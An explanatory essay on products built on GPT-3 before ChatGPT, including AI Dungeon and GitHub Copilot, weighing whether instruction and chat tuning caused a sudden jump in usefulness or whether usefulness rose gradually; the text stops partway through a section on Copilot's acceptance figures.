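# Products built on GPT-3 before ChatGPT, and whether they show usefulness rising gradually

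## GPT-3, its API and the claim that chat tuning caused a step change

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text, which OpenAI released in 2020. Over the next two and a half years, other firms paid for access to it and used it to build text games, tools for writing advertisements, software for customer-support staff, and chatbots. A descendant of GPT-3 completed code for programmers. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web chatbot built on a later model in the same line. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023.

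A common explanation for that burst is that GPT-3 already had most of the ability people found in ChatGPT and lacked only a little extra training in how to hold a conversation. The rival explanation is that products built on GPT-3 had been getting steadily more useful since 2020 and the public noticed late. Weighing the two requires knowing what the extra training consists of and when each part reached customers.

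### Base models and tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. A base model has learned nothing except this. In pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage, OpenAI adjusted GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside the model that training sets) so as to make real text, much of it from the internet, as probable as possible. The model computes the probability of a text of $n$ tokens as

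$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Nothing in that formula refers to a user or a request. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike explained that the model guesses how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage. A page with one such question may well list others. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

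Users of the base model had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the text they wanted. OpenAI (2020) told developers that they could "program" GPT-3 by showing it a few examples. To sort a shop's reviews, for example, a developer could paste in four old reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review with no label. The most likely next word is the new review's label. This is called few-shot prompting. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. OpenAI warned that success varied with the complexity of the task. Much of what early GPT-3 companies sold was a prompt that their customers never saw.

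Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. API customers could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data from the start, so a firm with good product descriptions could train it to write similar ones. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that makes a model carry out a request instead of just continuing the text. Chat tuning is instruction tuning on dialogue, so that the model acts as an assistant over several turns.

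Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate more highly, and a developer can use it for either kind of tuning. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT:

- Paid labellers wrote good answers to prompts that customers had submitted, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
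- Labellers ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer.
- OpenAI scored GPT-3's answers with the reward model and used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO to shift GPT-3 towards answers with higher scores.

Tuning on customers' tasks alone made the model worse at some academic language tests, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing a little of the original pretraining text into the last stage of tuning.

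OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT but different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it recast as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from their own conversations with the chatbot. A company could also chat-tune a model on well-written dialogues alone, without reinforcement learning. People who argue about ChatGPT often say "RLHF" when they mean chat tuning, which changes their claim.

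### The releases, June 2020 to November 2022

OpenAI sold its models through an API, a paid interface through which outside programs send text to the models and receive text back.

- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opened the API in private beta. Developers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it could go live. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes the beta as free for two months.
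- 22 September 2020: OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, and mentioned that the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications so far.
- 1 October 2020: Payment began. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* relies on details that the researcher Gwern Branwen posted on Reddit. One plan cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens, which is 5 cents per thousand, and 8 cents for every further thousand.
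- January 2021: OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on the API, in beta.
- Summer 2021: OpenAI and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. It ran on Codex, the GPT-3 descendant that OpenAI had trained on billions of lines of public code. On 10 August OpenAI (2021) opened Codex itself to outside developers in a private beta, at first for free.
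- 18 November 2021: OpenAI (2021) removed the waitlist. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once.
- 27 January 2022: OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on the API.
- 15 March 2022: OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, which could insert text into the middle of a document as well as add to its end. They cost the same as earlier versions of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. The date comes from a user's forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*.
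- 1 September 2022: The price of Davinci fell from $0.06 to $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, as Angela announced for OpenAI in *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (2022).
- 28 November 2022: OpenAI released text-davinci-003.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview".

The base model changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which the product names do little to make clear. OpenAI's index of its models, quoted in an answer on a Microsoft help forum, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, lists code-davinci-002 as a base model from a new series, GPT-3.5, trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. It lists text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned version of that model, and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002. ChatGPT also came from a GPT-3.5 model, one that finished training in early 2022. Comparing ChatGPT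 with the GPT-3 of 2020 therefore means comparing two base models as well as two kinds of tuning.

It is also not entirely clear when RLHF first reached customers. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes text-davinci-002 as the product of supervised fine-tuning, on human demonstrations and on the model's own highly scored samples, and text-davinci-003 as "a true reinforcement learning" model. Scale supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and had a stake in its success, but its account fits a January 2022 footnote in which OpenAI said that the InstructGPT models on the API used a slightly different training method from the published one. If the earlier instruction-tuned models were also trained without reinforcement learning, RLHF in the full sense reached API customers two days before ChatGPT was released.

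The price of a thousand tokens, roughly 750 English words or a page and a half, fell from six cents to two for Davinci and from 0.08 cents to 0.04 for Ada, the cheapest model. OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the reply, so instruction tuning also saved money wherever a one-line request could replace a page of examples. Angela attributed the cut to running the models more efficiently. It didn't apply to fine-tuned models, so a firm that had trained its own variant kept paying the old rate. Other products built on Davinci could spread faster in the autumn of 2022 because the model cost two-thirds less, without any change in what it could do.

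### What OpenAI counted in March 2021

Nine months after the beta opened, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day.

Viable, one of the applications, sold companies short summaries of their customer feedback. It gathered survey answers, help-desk tickets, chat logs and reviews, and used GPT-3 to pick out themes and sentiment. A manager could ask what frustrated customers about the checkout page and learn that it loaded slowly and that people wanted to edit their address there.

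Algolia, a search company, used GPT-3 to match questions in ordinary language with the passages that answer them. The Australian broadcaster ABC tried the product on its news archive with questions such as why a volcano erupts. In tests on 2.1 million news articles, Algolia measured precision of at least 91 per cent. It also answered complex questions accurately four times as often as it did with BERT, an earlier language model from Google. These are Algolia's own figures, published in publicity for its supplier, OpenAI, without the number of questions or a definition of "complex". Still, Algolia compared GPT-3 with earlier technology on a real task and reported a large gain, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT and in a product that didn't need a chatbot.

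The totals are much harder to use, because they count every word GPT-3 generated, whether or not anybody read or kept it. If all 4.5 billion daily words came from the 300 applications, each would average 15 million words a day, far more than a tool for summarising feedback could need. A few heavy users probably produced most of the volume, in which case the total mainly reflects their use. OpenAI did not say how many people used the applications, how many came back, or what they paid.

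OpenAI's figures also don't show a trend. It reported tens of thousands of applications for the API in September 2020, tens of thousands of developers building on it in March 2021, and tens of thousands again in November 2021. "Tens of thousands" could be accurate whether the number of developers tripled between March and November or stayed the same. The March figures are therefore good evidence that people had found uses for GPT-3 by then, but no evidence of how fast, if at all, those uses were growing.

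### The claim and the reply

OpenAI made the core of the step-change claim ten months before ChatGPT. It wrote that InstructGPT's training could be thought of as "unlocking" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out by prompting. The training used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, so it had little room to teach the model anything new. Yet labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prefix meant to put it into an instruction-following mode, so a slightly better prompt could not close the gap. A larger model would not have closed it by size alone either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, says at the start of its abstract that bigger models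 are not inherently better at following a user's intent.

The argument continues that by 2020 pretraining had given the model an ability to explain, summarise, draft and write code, but only people who were good at writing prompts could use it. Tuning that cost almost nothing compared with pretraining then made this ability available to everyone at once, which would explain how ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. On this view, the products of 2020 to 2022 were workarounds. Each company had found a prompt that got one useful behaviour out of the model, and sold that behaviour.

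This is a good argument, and the evidence on preferences is fairly solid for a company's test of its own product, since labellers who had written none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. But a labeller's preference for one answer over another does not show that either would save anyone an hour's work. The 2 per cent figure limits how much new ability the tuning could have added, but it does not measure how useful people already found the old model.

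The dates are a bigger problem for the claim that chat tuning caused a step change. OpenAI had instruction-tuned models on the API from January 2021 and made them the default in January 2022. If tuning had unlocked a lot of latent ability at once, developers and their customers should have noticed it then. A defender of the claim can answer that developers are not the public, and that chat tuning let ordinary people use the model without a developer in between. OpenAI was also wary of open-ended applications, which made it hard to launch a general chatbot on the API, so policy partly explains why there was no earlier ChatGPT. Both answers seem fair, but they attribute some of the change to who could reach the model and how, rather than to the tuning.

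According to the gradual-ramp reply, ChatGPT was one more release in a series that had been getting more useful since 2020. Over that time, base models improved, prompts got shorter, OpenAI dropped the waitlist and cut the price, and companies learned which tasks the models could do. ChatGPT made the combined result available on a free web page. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an MIT Technology Review article from March 2023, Liam Fedus of OpenAI says of the release: "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." This is weak support for the reply, because usefulness can jump without a fundamental advance. The reply depends on whether the products built on GPT-3 became more useful before November 2022, and whether anyone measured this.

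Comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, disagree about what made ChatGPT different from earlier models. One commenter held that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which is wrong because the base model had changed too. A reply described the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as real but modest, and guessed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. If so, the improvement could still be credited to chat tuning, but not to RLHF in particular. Another comment blamed the failure of earlier chatbots mainly on their underlying models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5. That would make pretraining responsible for much of the improvement. These are informed guesses, and apart from a mention of head-to-head comparisons, nobody in the exchange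 offers a measurement.

The disagreement matters because ChatGPT is an obvious precedent for the idea that adding one missing ingredient can suddenly make a model that looks mediocre useful to everyone. If that is what happened in 2022, the products people build on a model are weak evidence of what the same model could do after an inexpensive adjustment, and a forecaster who extends a trend line will miss the next jump. Companies and regulators would then do better to ask what today's systems lack and prepare for someone to supply it. If usefulness was already rising steadily, the trend in ordinary products was a fair guide, and people who expect sudden jumps need a different precedent. One case cannot settle how AI progress goes in general.

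### Two questions and five measures

A "step change" here means a rise on a named measure far larger than its earlier trend would predict. Testing the claim requires establishing whether there was a step, on which measure, and whether chat tuning caused it.

Five measures come up in the evidence, and they can easily part company.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can move without the others |
|---|---|---|
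| Model ability | Scores on fixed tests, or people's choices between two models' answers to the same prompt | A better model can sit behind a waitlist |
| Gain per use | Time saved or quality added when someone does a real task with the tool, compared with doing it without | A better interface can raise it while the model stays the same |
| Users | People who use a product in a given period | A free product can draw millions who try it once |
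| Revenue | What customers pay, often as a run rate: current revenue expressed as a yearly sum | Good marketing can raise it, and a price cut can lower it while use grows |
| Share of code or text written | The part of all the code or text in some setting that a model produced | It can grow because people accept more routine text |

For subscriptions, companies also call the run rate annual recurring revenue. A common measure for coding tools is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers keep, which is easy to confuse with the share of code the tool writes. A programmer who keeps a quarter of the suggestions may still type most of the program by hand, because the tool may offer suggestions only occasionally.

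The figure of 100 million users in January 2023 belongs to only one of the five rows in this table. Calling it a step change requires user counts for GPT-3 products from at least two dates before ChatGPT's launch, and even a clear jump in users would not settle whether the other four measures jumped too. Gain per use is the most direct measure of usefulness, but it is also the hardest to get, because someone has to watch people work with and without the tool.

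Chat tuning is only one of several possible causes of a step change. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT, the base model changed, OpenAI introduced instruction tuning and RLHF, and a product free to the public replaced one that developers had to pay for. The fairest test would vary only the dialogue tuning and hold everything else fixed. The closest comparison is between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released on the paid API two days earlier. Nobody can now rerun that comparison on the API, because OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw text-davinci-003 and the older GPT-3 models from 4 January 2024. The evidence therefore has to come from measurements made while the models were still running.

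## AI Dungeon: a text game that moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model writes the story as the player goes along. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built it on GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. His company, Latitude, moved the game to GPT-3 in July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened the API. The game otherwise stayed much the same, so players could compare two base models, neither tuned for chat, on the same task more than two years before ChatGPT.

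### How the game works

A player picks one of five genres, such as fantasy or cyberpunk, or writes their own opening, called a custom prompt. The model sets the scene in a few lines. The player types what their character does next, in any words they like, and the model continues from there. Text adventures of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Zork, relied on simple commands like "go west" and scenes a programmer had written in advance.

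The model keeps no memory between turns. On each turn, the game's software adds the player's new action to the recent story and sends the combined text to the model to continue. The software tidies the reply, for instance by cutting an unfinished last sentence, then shows it to the player and adds it to the story. The GPT-3 version sent only about the last 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If an action and its reply take up 100 tokens together, that covers about the last ten turns, so a character who left the story twenty turns ago may come back with a different name.

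Players had some ways around this. They could store a fact with a "remember" command, and the software would include it in the text at every turn. They could also rewrite the model's last passage, or undo it and try something else. A finished story is better than the model's average output because the player has removed the worst parts.

Storytelling suits a base model unusually well. The player wants the text to continue, so GPT-3's tendency to answer a question with more questions does little harm. Mistakes also matter less in a game. Alan Walton, Nick's brother and co-founder, says in TechBuzz's *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern* that GPT-3 frequently made basic logical errors and would be terrible as a doctor, but worked very well for more forgiving uses like entertainment. AI Dungeon is therefore useful for seeing how base models improved, but poorly suited to showing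 what instruction tuning adds.

### From a hackathon to GPT-3

Nick Walton wrote the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in March 2019, using a small GPT-2 model. The game gave players a list of actions to choose from. According to TechBuzz, Walton thought the model's single sentences made sense but that it couldn't write coherent paragraphs. Several thousand people still played the game.

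In November 2019, OpenAI released the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton fine-tuned it on interactive stories from a hobbyists' website and released AI Dungeon 2 on 5 December. Players could type any action in this version. They had to run his code on Google's servers, which was awkward for non-programmers, but Walton told Publishers Weekly that 100,000 people played in the first week. Walton and his brother founded Latitude and put the game on the web and on phones.

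Walton announced the GPT-3 version, Dragon, on AI Dungeon's blog on 14 July 2020. Latitude had worked with OpenAI for several weeks. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on data from the game, gathered feedback, and ran A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users. Only premium subscribers, who paid $10 a month, could use Dragon. Free players got Griffin, which ran on a smaller version of GPT-3.

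### What players noticed and what they paid for

According to Walton, players could tell "very clearly" when Latitude switched them to GPT-3, and many said they would pay just to use it. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and author, had tested the GPT-2 game in December 2019 by playing as a goose. She repeated the experiment in July 2020 and told Publishers Weekly that the difference in coherence was striking. The game now described her much more consistently as having wings and a beak and getting around by flying.

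This is decent evidence that the bigger model made a better game. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the full GPT-2, and players were doing the same thing with both. But Shane was comparing two versions of the whole product, seven months apart. Since the first version, Latitude had also added features for tracking quests and keeping details of the game world consistent, and had improved how it processed the model's output.

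Walton's own comparison makes Dragon look more impressive. His announcement compares a Dragon story with the game of a year earlier, meaning the hackathon version on the small GPT-2, and skips the much better model that came in between. He conceded that the Dragon story "may be slightly cherry picked", but said its coherence over hundreds of actions was normal for the model. A player quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* found the game much better at individual scenes than at an ongoing story, as one would expect with a memory of 750 words.

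Walton mentioned the A/B tests but gave no results. They could have shown how much of the improvement came from the model, since they can compare versions of the game on the same day. It would have helped to know how many players took part, and whether those with GPT-3 played longer or came back more often.

That players paid $10 is stronger evidence than praise, because they could keep using the smaller model for free. But some subscribers were probably paying to try GPT-3 rather than to get a better adventure. OpenAI's API was in private beta, and TechBuzz described AI Dungeon as one of the only ways for a novice to experience the model. People entered questions and essay openings as custom prompts and posted the results online to show what GPT-3 could do.

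On 2 August 2020 Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that AI Dungeon was a poor test of GPT-3. GPT-2 generated the first text after a custom prompt, an arrangement Latitude had made to prevent people from using the game as a back door to the API. Later replies came from GPT-3, but from a copy fine-tuned on text adventures, with some tokens disabled and the short memory described above. One customer objected that he had bought the premium version to get GPT-3. Walton answered that the GPT-2 step affected an extremely small number of requests. That may well be true of ordinary play, but someone who entered a single question and judged the model by the first reply was seeing only GPT-2, the 2019 model. Many of the demonstrations from that summer could have given a wrong impression of GPT-3 for this reason.

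Publishers Weekly gives the price of a subscription but not the number of subscribers. AI Dungeon still shows that some people would pay for a better base model as entertainment, and that they noticed the improvement even though nobody had tuned the model to hold a conversation. This counts against any version of the step-change claim in which GPT-3 was of no use to ordinary people until ChatGPT. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the game rewards continuing a story, and that GPT-3's untapped ability lay in other tasks.

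No one measured work done with the game either. Alan Walton told TechBuzz that he had seen writers use GPT-3 as an aid and produce work of similar quality at two to three times their usual pace. He was recalling what he had seen, and he didn't say how many writers there were or who judged the quality. He was also talking about GPT-3 as a writing tool, not about the game. The closest example for the game is a fantasy novel that Emily Bellavia wrote by taking turns with Dragon, crediting it as the writer and herself as the director. She valued the game because it brought back the fun of writing as a child without taking up too much of her time.

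### Counting the players

Reports measure AI Dungeon's audience in different ways. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* counts everyone who had played since launch. Publishers Weekly and TechBuzz give monthly active users, the number of people who played in a given month. Lee's article for the chip maker Nvidia, *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*, refers only to "users" and separately gives a figure of 150,000 new players a month.

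| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 100,000 | Players in the first week | Publishers Weekly |
| About six weeks later | Over 1 million | All players since launch | Utah Business |
| August 2020 | Over 1 million | Monthly active users | Publishers Weekly |
| Late 2020 | Over 2 million | Monthly active users | TechBuzz |
| February 2021 | 1.5 million | Monthly active users | TechBuzz |
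| Undated | Over 1.5 million | Users, with no period given | Lee |

The figures from 100,000 to 2 million don't form a single growth curve, because some count everyone who has ever played and others count monthly players. The total can only rise, while the monthly figure falls when more people leave than arrive. If 100,000 new people tried a game every month and none returned, it would have had 1.2 million players after a year but still only 100,000 a month. A million monthly players in August 2020 implies a far more active game than a million total players in early 2020, if both figures are right.

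The monthly figures alone don't show a steady rise either. They double between August and late 2020, then drop by a quarter by February 2021. The audience may have shrunk, or Latitude or a reporter may have counted differently, and three rounded figures aren't enough to tell which.

AI Dungeon passed a million players on GPT-2, half a year before the GPT-3 version, Dragon, so its early popularity didn't depend on GPT-3. A free and novel product can evidently attract many users with a fairly weak model. These figures don't include a monthly count from the GPT-2 period, so they don't show whether the switch to GPT-3 brought in more people.

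### What the game cost to run

Every turn requires running a large model, which is unusual for a game. Nick Walton recalled going from no users and no costs to hundreds of thousands of users and costs of thousands of dollars a day. Alan Walton estimated that less than 1 per cent of desktop users owned a graphics card that could run the December 2019 version. The GPT-3 version needed a cluster of machines in a data centre.

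Latitude cut some of its computing costs by switching to CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave's *AI Dungeon*, an account of its own customer, puts the saving at 76 per cent and quotes Nick Walton crediting the move with keeping the free version going. The saving can only have applied to models that Latitude ran itself, since GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers.

At Davinci's price before the September 2022 cut, sending the model 1,000 tokens of story would cost six cents a turn, not counting the text it generated. A $10 subscription would cover fewer than 170 such turns, and Walton's sample story ran to hundreds. Latitude may have had better terms, but a subscriber who played a lot could plausibly cost more than they paid. In PC Gamer's *This is the most demanding PC game in terms of GPU power* (2022), Walton says that running the machines at one point cost almost as much as paying the company's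 16 staff. Players' willingness to pay $10 therefore doesn't establish that GPT-3 was worth its cost to Latitude.

### The filter of April 2021

In early 2021 Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. It raised the matter with OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, and OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such material. Latitude agreed with the ban. According to AI Dungeon's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, OpenAI gave Latitude the choice of building a filter very quickly or adopting OpenAI's own, which also blocked sex and the violence common in fantasy adventures. Latitude built one and began testing it on 26 April without telling players.

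The filter worked badly. It stopped a story that mentioned an eight-year-old laptop and another about a ballerina with a twisted ankle. A player whose character was a mother could not hug her children goodbye before work. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and an automatic system banned some players by mistake. Some players lost their accounts over text the model had written. The models were partly at fault. Players found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's base model contained such material too.

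A security flaw made the loss of privacy worse. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, AI Dungeon acknowledged that an outsider got into its systems between 15 and 19 April. The outsider, a self-described security researcher, estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit, so many players had good reason to mind who read them.

Angry players set out to lower the game's rating on Google's app store, which fell to 2.6 from a high of 4.8. Within days, more than 6,000 people had joined the online forum of NovelAI, a planned competitor. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an openly available model that was far smaller than GPT-3 and outside OpenAI's control. Joining a forum doesn't show that someone would pay for the product, but these players were at least considering a weaker model in exchange for privacy and fewer restrictions.

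So the game's reputation collapsed while the model stayed roughly as capable as before. The dispute also helps explain OpenAI's caution about open-ended applications. With a custom prompt, players could use AI Dungeon almost as a general text generator, so OpenAI had to decide what it would allow strangers to generate. Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) records that the company announced a new approach agreed with OpenAI that same month.

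### Leaving OpenAI for a smaller model

Latitude nevertheless moved most of its business away from OpenAI. By July 2022 Dragon ran on Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, an Israeli competitor of OpenAI. Latitude kept the name "Dragon", so players' opinions of Dragon in 2022 are about AI21's model rather than GPT-3.

AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) gives two reasons for the game's move from OpenAI's models to AI21's. OpenAI's rules against violence didn't allow quests with swords and fights, and Latitude needed to spend less. After some experiments, AI21's team concluded that a smaller model would be enough and moved the game to Jurassic-1 Grande, which has 17 billion parameters. Replies came faster and cost less. Latitude spent some of the savings on a mode called Hydra, which generates several replies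 and picks the best one, much as players had been doing by hand with the undo button. AI21 claims that Hydra brought the quality close to that of larger models, and that Grande on its own did better than Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models.

AI21 is describing its own product here, and it gives no scores and doesn't describe the tests. If the claim is roughly right, a game that had used an enormous model to sell subscriptions could run acceptably by 2022 on one about a tenth of the size. That fits the view that usefulness rose gradually in one respect, because companies were learning to get acceptable results from cheaper models without chat tuning. But the gain was mostly in cost and speed, and AI21 doesn't claim that the stories were better than they had been on GPT-3.

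Latitude still runs AI Dungeon and now promises, in *How does content moderation work?*, that nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories. In August 2026 the company opened Voyage to everyone. Voyage is a separate role-playing platform that tracks inventory, health and relationships outside the model's text.

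## GitHub Copilot: adoption and measured effect on programmers

A programmer at work, like an AI Dungeon player, has already written part of a text and wants more of it, which is what a base model produces. Code also either works or fails, so researchers can time how long someone takes to write a working program. By the spring of 2022 they had timed programmers using GitHub Copilot, the code-completion tool that GitHub and its owner Microsoft had built on Codex.

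### How a suggestion reaches the programmer

Copilot is an extension for a code editor, the program in which a developer writes software. A suggestion reaches the screen in a few steps, which Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) of GitHub set out in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*:

- While the developer types, the extension checks whether this is a sensible moment to offer code. It waits if the cursor is in the middle of a word, for example.
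- It builds a prompt from the code in the editor. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month*, this included the open file and neighbouring or related files from the same project.
- It sends the prompt to Codex on a remote server, and drops the request if the developer has moved on before the reply arrives.
- Codex continues the code, and further rules determine how much of the continuation to show.
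- The developer presses one key to accept the suggestion or another to reject it, or just carries on typing. Anything accepted becomes part of the next prompt.

Suppose a developer has a file that loads a shop's orders. She types the comment "total value of last month's orders" and the first line of a new function. In public code, a comment like that usually comes just before the code it describes, so the most likely continuation is the function she wants. Like GPT-3, Codex just continued the document, but here that gave the right result.

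Copilot needed no chat because the developer's unfinished code was the prompt. She didn't have to learn to write prompts, and she could dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. Developers did start using comments to give instructions. Ryan Salva, GitHub's vice-president of product, told VentureBeat in June 2022 that people had begun writing better and longer comments during the preview, partly to get better suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues compare using Copilot to a conversation with a chatbot, in which each suggestion is a reply and the developer's edits are the next turn. The comparison is reasonable, but Codex didn't have to be trained on dialogue for Copilot to work.

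Copilot could take in only a small amount of context. GitHub warned in a statement quoted in ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* that Copilot might overlook a helpful function elsewhere in the project or even in the same file. Copilot also didn't test the code it suggested.

### What Codex could do on HumanEval

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe the research version of Codex. Copilot used a separate production version, so the paper's scores are only a guide to what Copilot's users got. The researchers trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of Python code from public GitHub projects. They expected GPT's earlier training on ordinary text to help, since people would describe what they wanted in English. It made training faster but the finished model no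 better, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. Codex therefore seems to have learned to program from a lot of extra training, unlike InstructGPT, whose tuning was tiny compared with its pretraining.

To test Codex, OpenAI researchers wrote a set of 164 small programming problems called HumanEval. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex might have seen the answers to published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. For example, one function must return the sum of all the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model writes the rest of the function, and an attempt counts only if it passes all of the problem's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average.

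A GPT model the same size as Codex but without its extra training solved none of the problems. Chen and colleagues also tested Tabnine, an autocomplete tool already on the market, and GPT-J, an openly available model whose training text included some code. Codex-S is a version of Codex that they fine-tuned further on functions known to work.

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 100 attempts |
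|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (largest free model) | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 70.2 per cent for Codex with 100 attempts, perhaps because of different sampling settings. Either figure is easy to misread. Chen and colleagues generated $n$ programs for each problem, usually 200, and counted the number $c$ that passed. They then worked out the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed:

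$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked at random from the $n$ all fail. If only one program in 200 works, a single attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, but 100 attempts have a 50 per cent chance. If ten in 200 work, the chance with 100 attempts is above 99.9 per cent. The 72 per cent therefore means that at least one of the 100 attempts was often right, and the tests could identify it. A Copilot user usually looks at one suggestion and has no tests for a function that doesn't exist yet, so 28.8 per cent is the more relevant figure. Without using the tests to choose, Chen and colleagues scored 44.5 per cent with Codex-S by generating 100 attempts and keeping the one whose tokens were, on average, most likely according to the model.

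Training on code raised the score from zero to 28.8 per cent, and the much smaller final round of tuning that produced Codex-S added nine points. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from the large-scale training. That improvement was a single large jump in measured model ability in 2021, well before ChatGPT. However, scores cannot fall below zero, and a harder or easier test would have made the jump look different.

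Codex was also much weaker than one might conclude from these numbers. Chen and colleagues gave it descriptions that chained together simple operations, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. On APPS, a harder set of problems, it solved about 4 per cent of the introductory problems with one attempt at each, and almost none of those from programming competitions. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished a first programming course to solve more of the HumanEval problems than Codex.

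### Preview users, subscribers and price

GitHub released Copilot as a free preview on 29 June 2021 and as a paid product on 21 June 2022, according to ACM Queue. At the paid release, GitHub reported that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview over the previous 12 months. Copilot cost $10 a month or $100 a year after a 60-day free trial. Students and maintainers of popular open-source projects could keep using it for free, and GitHub planned to offer it to companies later in the year. On 26 July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that Copilot had gained 400,000 subscribers since its release, according to CIO Dive.

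1.2 million users is a lot for a tool aimed only at programmers. About 4.6 million people worked in computing and mathematical jobs in the United States in 2021. But the figure counts everyone who used the preview at any point, including those who tried it once. Access also widened during the year. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) argues from interviews with Microsoft employees that access was limited to staff of the two companies and maintainers of popular projects who volunteered. That is hard to reconcile with 1.2 million users unless it describes only the early months, in which case some of the growth must reflect GitHub letting more people in.

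The 400,000 subscribers look like better evidence of usefulness, because subscribing normally means paying, but the figure may include people on trials. Nadella was speaking 35 days after the release, when anyone who had taken the full 60-day trial still had at least 25 days to decide whether Copilot was worth $10. Louis Castricato, a research intern at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that it saved him several hours a week and was well worth the price.

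### How 26 per cent and 40 per cent fit together

When Copilot went on sale, GitHub announced that it was writing nearly 40 per cent of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where developers had switched it on. ITPro noted that developers had accepted just 26 per cent of Copilot's suggestions, and called this "weak effectiveness" in its headline.

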